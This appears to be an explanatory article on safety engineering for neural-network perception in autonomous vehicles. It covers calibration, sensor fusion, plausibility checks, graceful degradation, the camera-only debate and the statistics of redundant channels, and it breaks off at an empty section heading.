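# Plausibility checks, graceful degradation and sensor fusion in safety-critical deep learning

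## Why a neural network needs safety measures around it

Cars, drones, aircraft and medical devices increasingly use deep neural networks to interpret sensor data, such as to find pedestrians in a camera image or a runway in the view from a cockpit. A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on labelled examples. The trained network is accurate on average but sometimes wrong, and its wrong outputs often look just like right ones.

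For this reason, engineers build a system around the primary network, the one whose output the system relies on in normal operation. They combine several sources of information into one estimate (sensor fusion). They test whether the output agrees with physics, its own history, a map or another source (plausibility checks). They also plan how the system will stay safe while doing less after it loses a capability (graceful degradation).

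A driverless shuttle shows what depends on this. It travels through a town centre at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, with a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves). From the moment the network detects an obstacle, 0.5 s pass before the brakes act. The brakes then slow the shuttle by 4 m/s². The stopping distance is the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance, v²/(2a):

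10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m

A person who steps out 20 m ahead is therefore safe if the network detects them at once. If detection comes half a second late, the shuttle travels another 5 m before braking. It then has only 10 m left to brake and hits the person at √(100 − 80) ≈ 4.5 m/s, about 16 km/h. If the network never detects the person, the shuttle hits them at 36 km/h.

### From an image to a list of detections

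The camera image enters the network as a grid of colour values. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) describes a typical detector, which gives each small patch of the image an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 to indicate whether it belongs to an object or to background. Each patch with a high enough score produces a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the supposed object, and a class such as "person" or "car". Neighbouring patches often produce boxes for the same object, so a pruning step called non-maximum suppression keeps the best-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap it heavily.

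This leaves a short list of boxes, each with a class and a score. A final threshold determines which of them the vehicle acts on. This threshold is hard to choose well, and *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites earlier work showing that common evaluations simply fix it at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5. A real person left off the list is a miss, or false negative, and a box that matches no real object is a false alarm, or false positive.

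A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the detection is right only if the detector is calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 detections with that score are correct. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration. The labels are all or nothing, which pushes scores towards the extremes, and Riedlinger and colleagues note that the usual result is overconfidence. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey from German research institutes and car companies, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) add that the problem is worst on data that was not in the network's training set, where a warning would be most useful.

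Engineers can partly correct calibration by rescaling the scores after training. But even perfect calibration doesn't account for objects the network misses. Suppose the shuttle passes 100 pedestrians and the network outputs 40 boxes, each with a score of 0.9, of which 36 are correct. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the network has missed 64 pedestrians.

Something close to this happens in measurements. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only and then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One of the better ones, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people by day and 36% at night. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the share of detections that are correct, was tiny in both cases: 0.021 by day and 0.014 at night, taken over all four object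 classes. Anyone who watched only this number would have concluded that the network did slightly better after dark. (A different detector, DETR, had badly wrong scores even by day, with an error of 0.44, and 0.58 at night.)

The drop would probably be smaller in a real product, because a manufacturer would include night images in the training data. The day and night images here also came from different datasets, so differences in cameras and streets may account for part of it. The mismatch between scores and misses would remain, because the calibration error is based on the scores of predicted boxes, and a missed person has no box. Riedlinger and colleagues point out that a conventional detector gives no probability that an area without boxes is free of obstacles. Their own design does, but it is a research model.

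*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises two earlier studies that fit the same pattern. In one, a detector given unfamiliar data erred mostly by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear air.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The network missed the pedestrians at night even though the camera and computer worked and the network performed the calculation that its training had produced. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which means that a system gives a wrong result while every part works as built, because the design or training does not cover the situation. The definition in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers both gaps in the specification and shortfalls in performance.

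A fault is something broken, such as a dead sensor, a software bug or a flipped memory bit. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can turn a stored 0 into a 1, and if that bit belongs to the network, the output may change. In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues injected such errors into several object detectors. In the worst cases, a single flipped bit added more than 100 phantom objects to an image or removed about 90% of the correct detections.

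Most bit flips in a network's weights have little effect. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped pairs of bits in the weights of openpilot, a driver-assistance system in use on real cars, and ran it in a simulator. Randomly chosen pairs made the car follow another vehicle too closely in 0.5% of runs. Pairs chosen by a search algorithm for maximum effect did so in 31% of runs, and in 42% when the flip also came at a bad moment. Because the weights stay in memory, the corruption carried over from one image to the next.

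*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) describes how an insufficiency in a network used for highly automated driving (HAD) leads to harm. The insufficiency lies dormant until a particular input, the triggering event, turns it into an error such as a missed detection. Whether the error then becomes a failure of the whole vehicle depends on the situation. If the shuttle's network misses someone on the far pavement, there are no consequences, but the same miss 15 m ahead in the lane causes an accident.

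The two kinds of problem can be hard to tell apart when observing a system from the outside. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces missed detections to poor generalisation, degraded input and synchronisation errors between components. The terminology is also inconsistent. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) count fog and rain as "environmental faults" for convenience, while acknowledging that a sensor in fog is not faulty under the ISO definitions.

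Distinguishing insufficiencies from faults is still worthwhile because they need different remedies. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives this as the reason ISO 21448 treats insufficiencies separately from the faults covered by an older standard, ISO 26262, even though manufacturers then have to keep two sets of safety documents consistent.

Running identical copies of a network protects against random hardware faults, but not against mistakes the network makes when its hardware is working. In triple modular redundancy, a classic defence against such faults, three identical copies do the same calculation and the majority wins. If radiation corrupts one copy of the shuttle's network, the other two outvote it. But three intact copies given the same night image will do the same arithmetic, miss the same person and agree that the road is empty.

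Running identical copies of a network can even reduce accuracy. Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025) point out in *NAPER* that identical copies cannot be more accurate together than one alone, and that on a small computer they compete for processing time, so each has to be smaller. With 200 ms per image, a single network classified nearly 75% of test images correctly, while the triplicated version classified about 67% correctly. Averaging the outputs of two networks with different weights brought accuracy back to about 74%. Using different weights is a first step, but it does not guarantee that the networks fail on different images.

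Copying does not protect against every fault either. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, the units that measure a rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was a backup for the other. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a number conversion in the software caused an unhandled error, and both units shut down almost together. The rocket veered off course and broke up. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the hardware in both units still worked. The mistake was in the design, which the backup shared. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several channels fail together. A channel is a path from sensor to decision that can do all or part of the task without the other paths.

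### Combining, checking and reacting

Protection against insufficiencies has to come from something that differs from the primary network in a relevant way. In the shuttle, the lidar and the radar each feed a separate channel. Darkness can ruin a camera image but has little effect on lidar and radar, which emit their own laser light or radio waves. These sensors have other weaknesses. Possenti and colleagues list fog, rain and absorptive surfaces for lidar, and stray reflections that produce ghost objects for radar. Fusion merges the channels into a single picture of the vehicle's surroundings.

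Plausibility checks can catch inconsistencies, such as when the lidar registers a compact group of points 20 m ahead where the camera network reports nothing, or when a pedestrian vanishes from the list of detected objects between one image and the next. A runtime monitor, a component that observes the primary network during operation, can run these checks and raise an alarm when the system should not rely on the output.

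The vehicle may then slow down, switch to a simpler controller, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre such as pulling over. This manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, the stable and usually stopped state that a system is meant to reach when it cannot continue. The same applies when the shuttle leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and speeds it is designed for. A stopped vehicle is not always safe. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment by the engineering association on draft United Nations rules, notes that the draft requires no report when a vehicle reaches what the draft calls a "mitigated risk condition" in an unsafe place.

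This order of combining, checking and reacting roughly follows the flow of data, but a monitor can also check a single sensor before fusion, and fusion can then give that sensor less weight. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019), the survey from which this grouping comes, shows this arrangement. Written after the fatal Uber crash of 2018, it names three pillars: diverse redundancy (different methods for the whole path from sensing to steering and braking), information fusion and runtime monitoring. It does not treat the vehicle's reaction as a separate pillar.

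A year later Sämann and colleagues, who worked at Valeo and Volkswagen, listed sensor fusion and monitoring among many other safety mechanisms. They also briefly described the full chain, in which a monitor detects input unlike the training data and passes this on to fusion, and the vehicle slows down. Treating degradation alongside fusion and checking gives that last step the attention it deserves, and makes diverse redundancy a question of which sources to choose.

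Houben and colleagues observed that most safety mechanisms address only one insufficiency, so a complex system will need several. These three measures are also interdependent, since each can be useless without the others. Suppose the shuttle is on a dark street and its camera network misses a person 20 m ahead. If the camera is the only source, its object list is empty and a plausibility check has nothing to examine. Comparing with earlier images does not help either if the person was never on the list. If a lidar detects the person, the two sensors' results differ, but the system still has to check for that difference. A fusion rule that accepts only objects confirmed by both sensors would silently discard the lidar's correct detection.

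If the monitor raises the alarm, the shuttle must start braking at most a quarter of a second later than usual, because it needs 17.5 of the 20 m to stop. An alarm that is only logged does not protect the person in the road. A badly chosen response can be as bad as none. On Ariane 5, the software detected the error and then shut the processor down, as specified. The Inquiry Board thought the units could instead have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

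The opposite gap is just as dangerous. A shuttle with a flawless routine for pulling over will still drive into the person at 36 km/h if no alarm starts the routine. Pulling over also requires the shuttle to find free space at the roadside. If it has just rejected its camera data as unreliable and has no other perception channel, it has to pull over without being able to detect that space.

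## Choosing information sources and combining them

A second sensor is most useful if it keeps working in the conditions where the first one fails. The shuttle's designers therefore need to know what each source measures and what makes that measurement unreliable. They also have to choose when to combine the sources in the processing, and how.

### What each source measures and what defeats it

A camera records colour and fine detail, and it is the only one of the shuttle's three sensors that can read a road sign or distinguish a red light from a green one. But it depends on ambient light, so darkness and glare can both spoil the image. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis with cameras, lidar and radar, says that raindrops, road grime and ice also cause trouble for ordinary car cameras, and fits its own with cleaning systems. However, Pplware's *Waymo revela o erro que está a impedir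 a Tesla* recounts a case described by Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, in which the wipers could not remove a branch stuck to a car, and the car used its other sensors to get back to base.

A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it, for example from an object's apparent size or the difference between two views. EVKX's *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* points out that the uncertainty of these estimates changes with texture, lighting and how unfamiliar the scene is.

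Lidar produces a three-dimensional point cloud. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports millimetre-level precision. Fog, rain, absorptive surfaces and heavy spray from wet roads can degrade lidar data, and highly reflective signs can distort the point cloud. Small or distant objects produce only a few points.

Radar measures speed directly, because a moving object changes the frequency of the radio waves it reflects (the Doppler effect). It also works through fog, rain and dust. Its picture is coarser, especially in the vertical direction, so a conventional radar may not separate a stationary car from the bridge above it. AEE Mobility's *Mobileye* describes this as a problem that imaging radar, a newer type, is meant to solve.

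A high-definition map shows lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, and bad weather does not affect it. Waymo treats its maps as another input, which helps most in poor visibility. But a map cannot show pedestrians, and after roadworks it is wrong until someone updates it. The vehicle also has to know its own position, since an error of half a metre shifts everything on the map by half a metre.

Radio messages can cover places the vehicle's own sensors cannot reach, such as the street around a corner. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that transmits its state, so the vehicle can confirm what its camera detected. But messages can arrive late or not at all. If a message about a cyclist moving at 5 m/s is 0.3 s old, the cyclist is now 1.5 m further on. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) mentions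 DAIR-V2X, a benchmark for vehicles and roadside sensors whose reference method compensates for such delays.

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) measured some of these weaknesses by testing detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, with simulated bad weather at five levels of severity. The scores below are for the most severe level. They are given as mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

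| Condition | Camera only (DETR3D) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Camera and lidar (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Sun glare | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

In fog, combining the camera and lidar works much better than using either sensor alone. In the heaviest snow, all three detectors fail because the simulated snow degrades both sensors. In the next-heaviest snow, lidar alone scores 11.9 and the combination scores 7.0, so adding the camera may have worsened detection, though the detectors also differ in other ways.

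The night result in the table is less certain than it looks, because the simulation darkens the images but leaves the lidar data unchanged. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that CenterPoint scores 35.4 on real night recordings from nuScenes and 56.2 on all the validation recordings. Night traffic also has a different mix of roads and road users, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to darkness.

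### Raw data, features or finished detections

Engineers can combine sensor data at three points between the raw data and a list of objects. In early fusion, they merge the raw data before any network interprets it. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) describes the usual method for radar and cameras, in which a calibration matrix projects each radar point onto the camera image. The matrix encodes the relative position and angle of the two sensors. The same method works for lidar, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of colouring lidar points from the camera image.

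The network then has all the detail from both sensors and can use traces that would be too faint in either sensor's data alone. However, it is sensitive to misalignment. If a bump turns the shuttle's lidar by 1°, its points shift sideways by about 35 cm at a distance of 20 m, and some of the points from a pedestrian land on the wall behind. Because this error enters at the start, it affects all later processing. Engineers can still check each sensor's raw data, for example whether the lidar delivers the usual number of points, but they have no separate camera and lidar results to compare.

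In mid-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, which turns the data into features, arrays of numbers that represent shapes, edges and other patterns useful for the task. The system places both sets of features on a common grid, usually a bird's-eye view (BEV) of the ground around the vehicle, and another network converts the grid into detections. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, notes that mid-level fusion depends less on exact calibration than early fusion does. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as the most popular choice in recent camera-radar research.

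Features are hard to check because the individual numbers have no meaning that an engineer could compare with the street. One remedy is to add an output to each sensor's network that produces a separate list of objects for that sensor. Without this output, an error in one sensor can spread unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues found that corrupted features from one sensor can suppress correct information from the other once both are in the shared grid.

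Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and then combines their lists of detected objects. Engineers can test each detector separately, and a plausibility check can compare the lists while the vehicle drives. If a sensor fails, the lists from the others remain intact. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) credits late fusion with high reliability for this reason, but also describes it as the coarsest method and often the least accurate. Detail that could have settled a doubtful case is discarded before the lists are combined. For example, if the camera and the lidar each have a faint indication of a person, and both indications fall below their detectors' thresholds, the person appears on neither list.

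An error in one detector stays in its own list until the lists are merged, but merging can also cause errors. If the camera places a person at 21.5 m and the lidar places one at 20 m, the system has to decide whether this is one person or two. If it wrongly treats them as two, each has only one sensor's support, and a strict rule may reject both.

Actual designs often mix these approaches. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes a system for ships that first finds candidate objects in the camera image. The system then projects the lidar points onto the image and combines both sensors' confidence scores to confirm each target and estimate its position. An object that the camera network misses never becomes a candidate, even if it shows clearly in the lidar data.

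*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends mid-level fusion within a vehicle and the exchange of finished detections between vehicles, which needs less bandwidth. It recommends keeping a raw-data path only where the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) requires one. The advice is sensible for accuracy, but it leaves the shuttle without an independent check on the fused network's detections. A separate lidar detector running beside the network would provide one, but would need extra computing.

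### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

When sensors disagree, the system needs a rule for how much each one counts. The standard one is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds:

odds after the measurement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the measurement if a pedestrian is there, divided by its probability if nobody is there. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian at a given spot on the shuttle's route is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The camera network reports a pedestrian, and such a report is 50 times as likely when someone is there as when nobody is. The odds rise to 50 to 99, a probability of 50/(50 + 99) ≈ 34%. The report is strong evidence, but pedestrians are so rare at this spot that most reports are false.

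The shuttle's lidar detects 95% of pedestrians and falsely reports one at 4.75% of empty spots. A lidar detection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.0475 = 20, and a non-detection has a ratio of 0.05/0.9525 ≈ 0.05. The result depends heavily on which of the two occurs:

- If the lidar also detects the pedestrian, the odds become 1,000 to 99, or about 91%.
- If the lidar detects nothing, the odds become 2.5 to 99, or about 2.5%.

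Now suppose the lidar detects nothing because the person is wearing a coat that absorbs laser light. The camera was right, but combining its output with the lidar's gives an estimate of 2.5%, so the shuttle keeps driving.

The arithmetic was correct, but the ratio of 0.05 was an average over all pedestrians and all weather. If the lidar misses half of all people in dark coats, a non-detection has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 for them, and the probability is 21% instead of 2.5%. Good fusion therefore needs likelihood ratios for the current conditions. The system can often estimate fog density and adjust the ratios for it, but not for the coat of a person it hasn't detected.

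The same rule shows what late fusion loses when it discards weak evidence. One faint indication with a likelihood ratio of 12 gives a probability of only 11%. Two such indications together raise the odds to 144 to 99, a probability of 59%.

Waymo calls its maps a "prior", the statistical term for what a system assumes before it measures anything. If the map marks a pedestrian crossing where the chance of a pedestrian is 5%, the same camera detection raises that chance to 72% instead of 34%. If the lidar then detects nothing, the estimate is still about 12%. An outdated map that lacks the crossing removes this advantage.

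A fused probability can also hide a disagreement between sensors. The 2.5% suggests that the road is probably empty, although one sensor has just reported a person. The Dempster–Shafer method, which Cheng and colleagues list as an alternative to Bayes' rule, makes such conflicts visible. It divides each source's belief between "pedestrian", "empty" and "don't know". Suppose the camera assigns 0.8 to "pedestrian" and 0.2 to "don't know", while the lidar, in fog, assigns 0.5 each to "empty" and "don't know". The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The method removes this part and rescales the rest, which gives 0.67 for "pedestrian", 0.17 for "empty" and 0.17 for "don't know". The system can also use the conflict of 0.4 as a warning. However, someone has to choose the initial beliefs, and there is no obvious way to measure them.

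### Voting rules

Voting is simpler because each sensor only outputs yes or no. The shuttle's camera misses 1% of pedestrians, its lidar 2% and its radar 5%. Their false alarm rates per check are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. This lidar is more accurate than the one in the previous example. If the errors are independent, multiplying and adding probabilities gives the miss and false alarm rates for each voting rule.

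With "camera OR lidar", one detection is enough. The system misses a pedestrian only if both sensors do, so the miss rate is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Either sensor can cause a false alarm, so the false alarm rates add up to about 0.003. "Camera AND lidar" requires both sensors to detect the pedestrian, so the miss rates add up to about 0.03 and the false alarm rates multiply to 0.000002. With "two of three", the system misses a pedestrian if any two sensors do. The three pairs contribute 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.001, for a total miss rate of about 0.0017.

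The table also gives the number of false alarms per hour if the shuttle checks the road ten times a second, and the miss rate when mud covers the camera and it reports nothing.

| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Miss rate with camera covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.01 | 0.001 | 36 | 1 |
| Camera OR lidar | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 108 | 0.02 |
| Camera AND lidar | 0.03 | 0.000002 | 0.07 | 1 |
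| Two of three | 0.0017 | 0.00003 | 1.2 | 0.07 |

Adding a lidar with the AND rule makes the shuttle miss three times as many pedestrians as the camera alone. The OR rule misses very few, but it makes the shuttle brake for no reason 108 times an hour, which makes it unusable and may lead other drivers to hit it from behind. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a detection to appear in several images in a row. At ten images a second, each additional image means the shuttle travels another metre before it brakes.

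"Two of three" is a reasonable compromise as long as all three sensors work. Once the camera is covered, the rule becomes "lidar AND radar", and the miss rate rises from 0.0017 to about 0.07. If the system recognises that the camera is covered, it should switch to a different rule. "Lidar OR radar" would reduce the miss rate to 0.001, with a false alarm rate of about 0.012. A driverless shuttle could accept that many false alarms for the short time it takes to stop, but not for the rest of its shift.

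Real channels do worse than these figures because their errors are partly correlated. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, paired two networks that misread 1.60% and 0.42% of handwritten digits. The two agreed on the same wrong answer for 0.19% of the digits, about 28 times the rate at which both would be wrong if their errors were independent.

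### When a learned fusion network loses a sensor

A network that has learned to fuse features may respond less predictably to a missing sensor than Bayes' rule or voting does. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar data from BEVFusion, a well-known mid-level design, its score fell from 66.9 to 0.0, even though all the cameras still worked. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same recordings. When they removed the cameras instead, BEVFusion's score fell only to 56.2, about what a lidar-only detector achieves.

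Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. First, lidar is the better source of positions, so during training the network comes to depend on it and makes too little use of the cameras, which they call modality dominance (a modality is a type of sensor). Second, the last part of the network receives lidar and camera features side by side. If the lidar half is empty, the combination is unlike anything in the training data, and the network cannot use the intact camera half. Other designs depend on lidar by construction. *CrossRay3D* (2025) attributes the detector TransFusion's failure without lidar to its two-stage design.

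One remedy is sensor dropout, which removes a sensor at random during training so that the network learns to work without it. Zhang and colleagues used cameras and lidar together in half of the training samples, cameras alone in a quarter and lidar alone in a quarter. With this training, BEVFusion's score without lidar rose to only 12.1, while its score with both sensors fell by more than 10 points. CMT, a detector with a different architecture that was designed with dropout in mind, does much better.

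Another approach gives each sensor a part of the network that works without the others, often called an expert, and trains a router to choose between the experts. Grace-BEV, by Zhang and colleagues, places camera features on the grid in two ways, one using lidar to determine depth and the other using only the images. The router mixes the two based on the lidar features, and a further layer reduces the weight of features that appear corrupted. The order of training matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues first train the camera-only path, then the router and the fusion layer, and finally everything together. When they trained everything together from the start, the score was 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar.

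Park and colleagues' design, MoME, has three experts, which use camera features, lidar features or both. A router assigns each candidate object to one of them, based on the features around its position. Both papers measured what happens when all data from one type of sensor disappears:

| Source | Detector | Both sensors | Lidar lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
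| Zhang and colleagues | BEVFusion with sensor dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| Park and colleagues | BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| Park and colleagues | CMT (uses sensor dropout) | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| Park and colleagues | MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

The two expert designs lose no performance in normal operation and avoid the collapse. They also add little computing time; Grace-BEV adds 0.05 ms to about 41 ms. But without lidar, Grace-BEV scores almost the same as the separate camera-only detector (32.8 against 32.6). A good fallback recovers what the remaining sensor can do by itself, which here is about half the normal score, so the vehicle still has to slow down or stop.

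The router is essential. When Park and colleagues instead had all three experts process every object and kept the result with the highest confidence score, accuracy with both sensors working fell from 70.3 to 33.4. The experts' scores were not calibrated against each other, so a bad detection from one expert could outscore a good one from another. Late fusion has the same problem whenever it compares raw scores from different detectors.

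The router also cannot replace a runtime monitor. In Grace-BEV, the average weight of the lidar-guided path fell only from 0.81 to 0.49 when the lidar was completely missing, and Zhang and colleagues state that this weight is not a calibrated measure of the lidar's reliability. When the lidar was missing, MoME's router sent 92% of the candidate objects to the camera expert, but in fog and at night it sent 99% to the expert that uses both sensors, just as in good conditions. MoME still performed well in fog, but nobody could have detected the fog from the router's behaviour.

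These tests mostly remove a sensor's data cleanly, which is probably the easiest case. A lidar misaligned by a bump keeps returning plausible points in the wrong places. Zhang and colleagues also tested misalignment, with rotations of up to 5° and delays of up to three frames between the sensors, and Grace-BEV scored higher than BEVFusion throughout. All these scores are averages over ten object classes, so they do not show how often a detector misses a pedestrian 20 m ahead.

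Deliberate attacks are harder still to handle, because an attacker can choose the most damaging error. Researchers have misled fused detectors by manipulating only one of the sensors, so adding a second sensor does not guarantee protection. The risk depends largely on how heavily the fusion relies on the attacked sensor. If a network fails without lidar, the lidar is an obvious target, while separate channels at least leave a disagreement that a plausibility check can detect.

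### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla has concluded that its cars are better off without radar and ultrasonic sensors. According to its support page, it removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. It then began to remove the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances when parking. Tesla's reasoning, as Electrek (2022) summarises it, is that roads are designed for people, who navigate by sight, so a car should do the same with cameras and neural networks and not let radar data "pollute" the system.

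Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the argument more sharply in an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025). He wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He gave this ambiguity as the reason Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. That was wrong even then. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways around Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel, and by February 2026 Waymo said its cars had driven fully autonomously on a growing network of freeways.

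Using only cameras also has practical advantages. EVKX notes that cameras are cheap and compact, that a car needs them anyway to understand the road, and that a single perception system can learn from the video of a large fleet. Using fewer types of sensor also reduces calibration. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported in 2021 that cost was one of Musk's main objections to lidar. This objection has become weaker, since Waymo says that lidar prices have dropped significantly over the last five years.

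Evidence from fusion research partly supports Tesla. An additional sensor can make a system worse, as when BEVFusion loses its lidar and scores below a camera-only detector, or when an AND rule triples the number of missed pedestrians. A conventional radar that cannot tell a stopped car from a bridge also produces false alarms, and braking for them annoys and endangers people.

But engineers can answer Musk's question with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to whichever sensor is more reliable in the current conditions, or with a voting rule, which can favour whichever one reports an obstacle. Removing the radar removes the disagreement, but the camera is wrong just as often, and the car has nothing left to check it against. The analogy with human drivers is also weaker than it sounds because, as EVKX points out, people have movable heads, memory and physical intuition, and can stop when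 they are uncertain.

Tesla's own evidence is limited. Thubron, in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*, reports Tesla's claim that the Model 3 and Model Y kept or improved their safety ratings without radar. Those ratings cover driver assistance in standard tests, with a person responsible for the car, so they are weak evidence about driverless operation. Tesla also restricted some functions at first, limiting automatic steering to 75 mph in cars without radar until May 2022. US regulators have investigated how its system warns drivers when visibility is poor.

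Drawing on more than 200 million driverless miles, Waymo argues that cameras are necessary but not sufficient. Dolgov accepts that people drive with their eyes alone, and he calls cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for a system that aims only to match human drivers. His objection, as Pplware reports it, is that a camera-only system stops getting safer before it is safe enough for driverless use. In one of his examples, a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed practically nothing, while the lidar clearly registered a pedestrian at the roadside.

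Such cases show that lidar can detect people whom a camera misses. The 200 million miles show that a system with three types of sensor can work, but not that a camera-only system would have failed on the same roads, because Waymo did not run one for comparison. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the answer.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to car manufacturers, also uses several types of sensor but disagrees with Waymo about fusing them. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that sensors which all feed one model of the world complement each other but do not back each other up. Mobileye therefore builds two subsystems, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar, that each produce a complete picture of the surroundings. It tested each subsystem in a separate fleet of cars to make sure that each can work without the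 other. In the finished vehicle, the camera subsystem is primary and the radar-lidar subsystem is the backup.

The main attraction of using two subsystems is easier testing. In describing its safety methodology, Mobileye reasons that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. If the vehicle is allowed one such miss per 100 million hours, each subsystem is allowed one per 10,000 hours. Mobileye estimates that this can reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

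The multiplication only works if the vehicle reacts when either subsystem reports an object. Under this OR rule, the vehicle inherits the false alarms of both subsystems, so Tesla's complaint about contention is strongest here. Each subsystem must also be able to do the whole job. Radar and lidar cannot detect whether a traffic light is red, so the second channel needs another source for that task, such as the radio signal from the traffic light that Cheng and colleagues suggest. Most importantly, the two subsystems must fail independently. They would not do so in heavy snow, which reduced the performance of both the camera-only and the lidar-only detector to almost nothing in Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

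## Testing whether redundant channels fail independently

Mobileye multiplies the miss probabilities of its two subsystems, which is valid only if they fail independently, meaning that a failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Assuming independence can reduce the necessary test driving by a factor of thousands, so engineers need to know how far the assumption holds for their own channels.

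### How much testing independence saves

Suppose a system fails at a rate of p per hour. The probability that it drives N hours without a failure is about e^(−pN). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, engineers need a test so long that a system with rate p would pass it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pN) to 0.05 gives the rule of three:

N = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

Demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour requires about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would take 34 years to accumulate them, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

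With two independent channels, each one only has to stay below 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, as in Mobileye's calculation. That takes about 3 × 10⁴ hours per channel, which the same fleet could drive in 30 hours. (Being 95% confident of both results together takes slightly more, about 3.7 × 10⁴ hours each.)

Multiplying hourly rates gives the probability that both channels fail at some point in the same hour, but the shuttle is only in danger if the failures overlap. If each failure lasts one second, independent failures overlap about 6 × 10⁻¹² times per hour, far below the product. If each lasts ten hours because nobody notices a dirty sensor, they overlap about 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is 20 times the product. A proper calculation therefore includes how long failures last, or uses the probability of a miss per pedestrian encountered.

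Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated the cost of showing by direct testing that a camera network causes far fewer fatal accidents than German drivers do. Even with their most favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost €1.16 trillion to label, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million images, and three to 1.5 million.

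### One-sided independence

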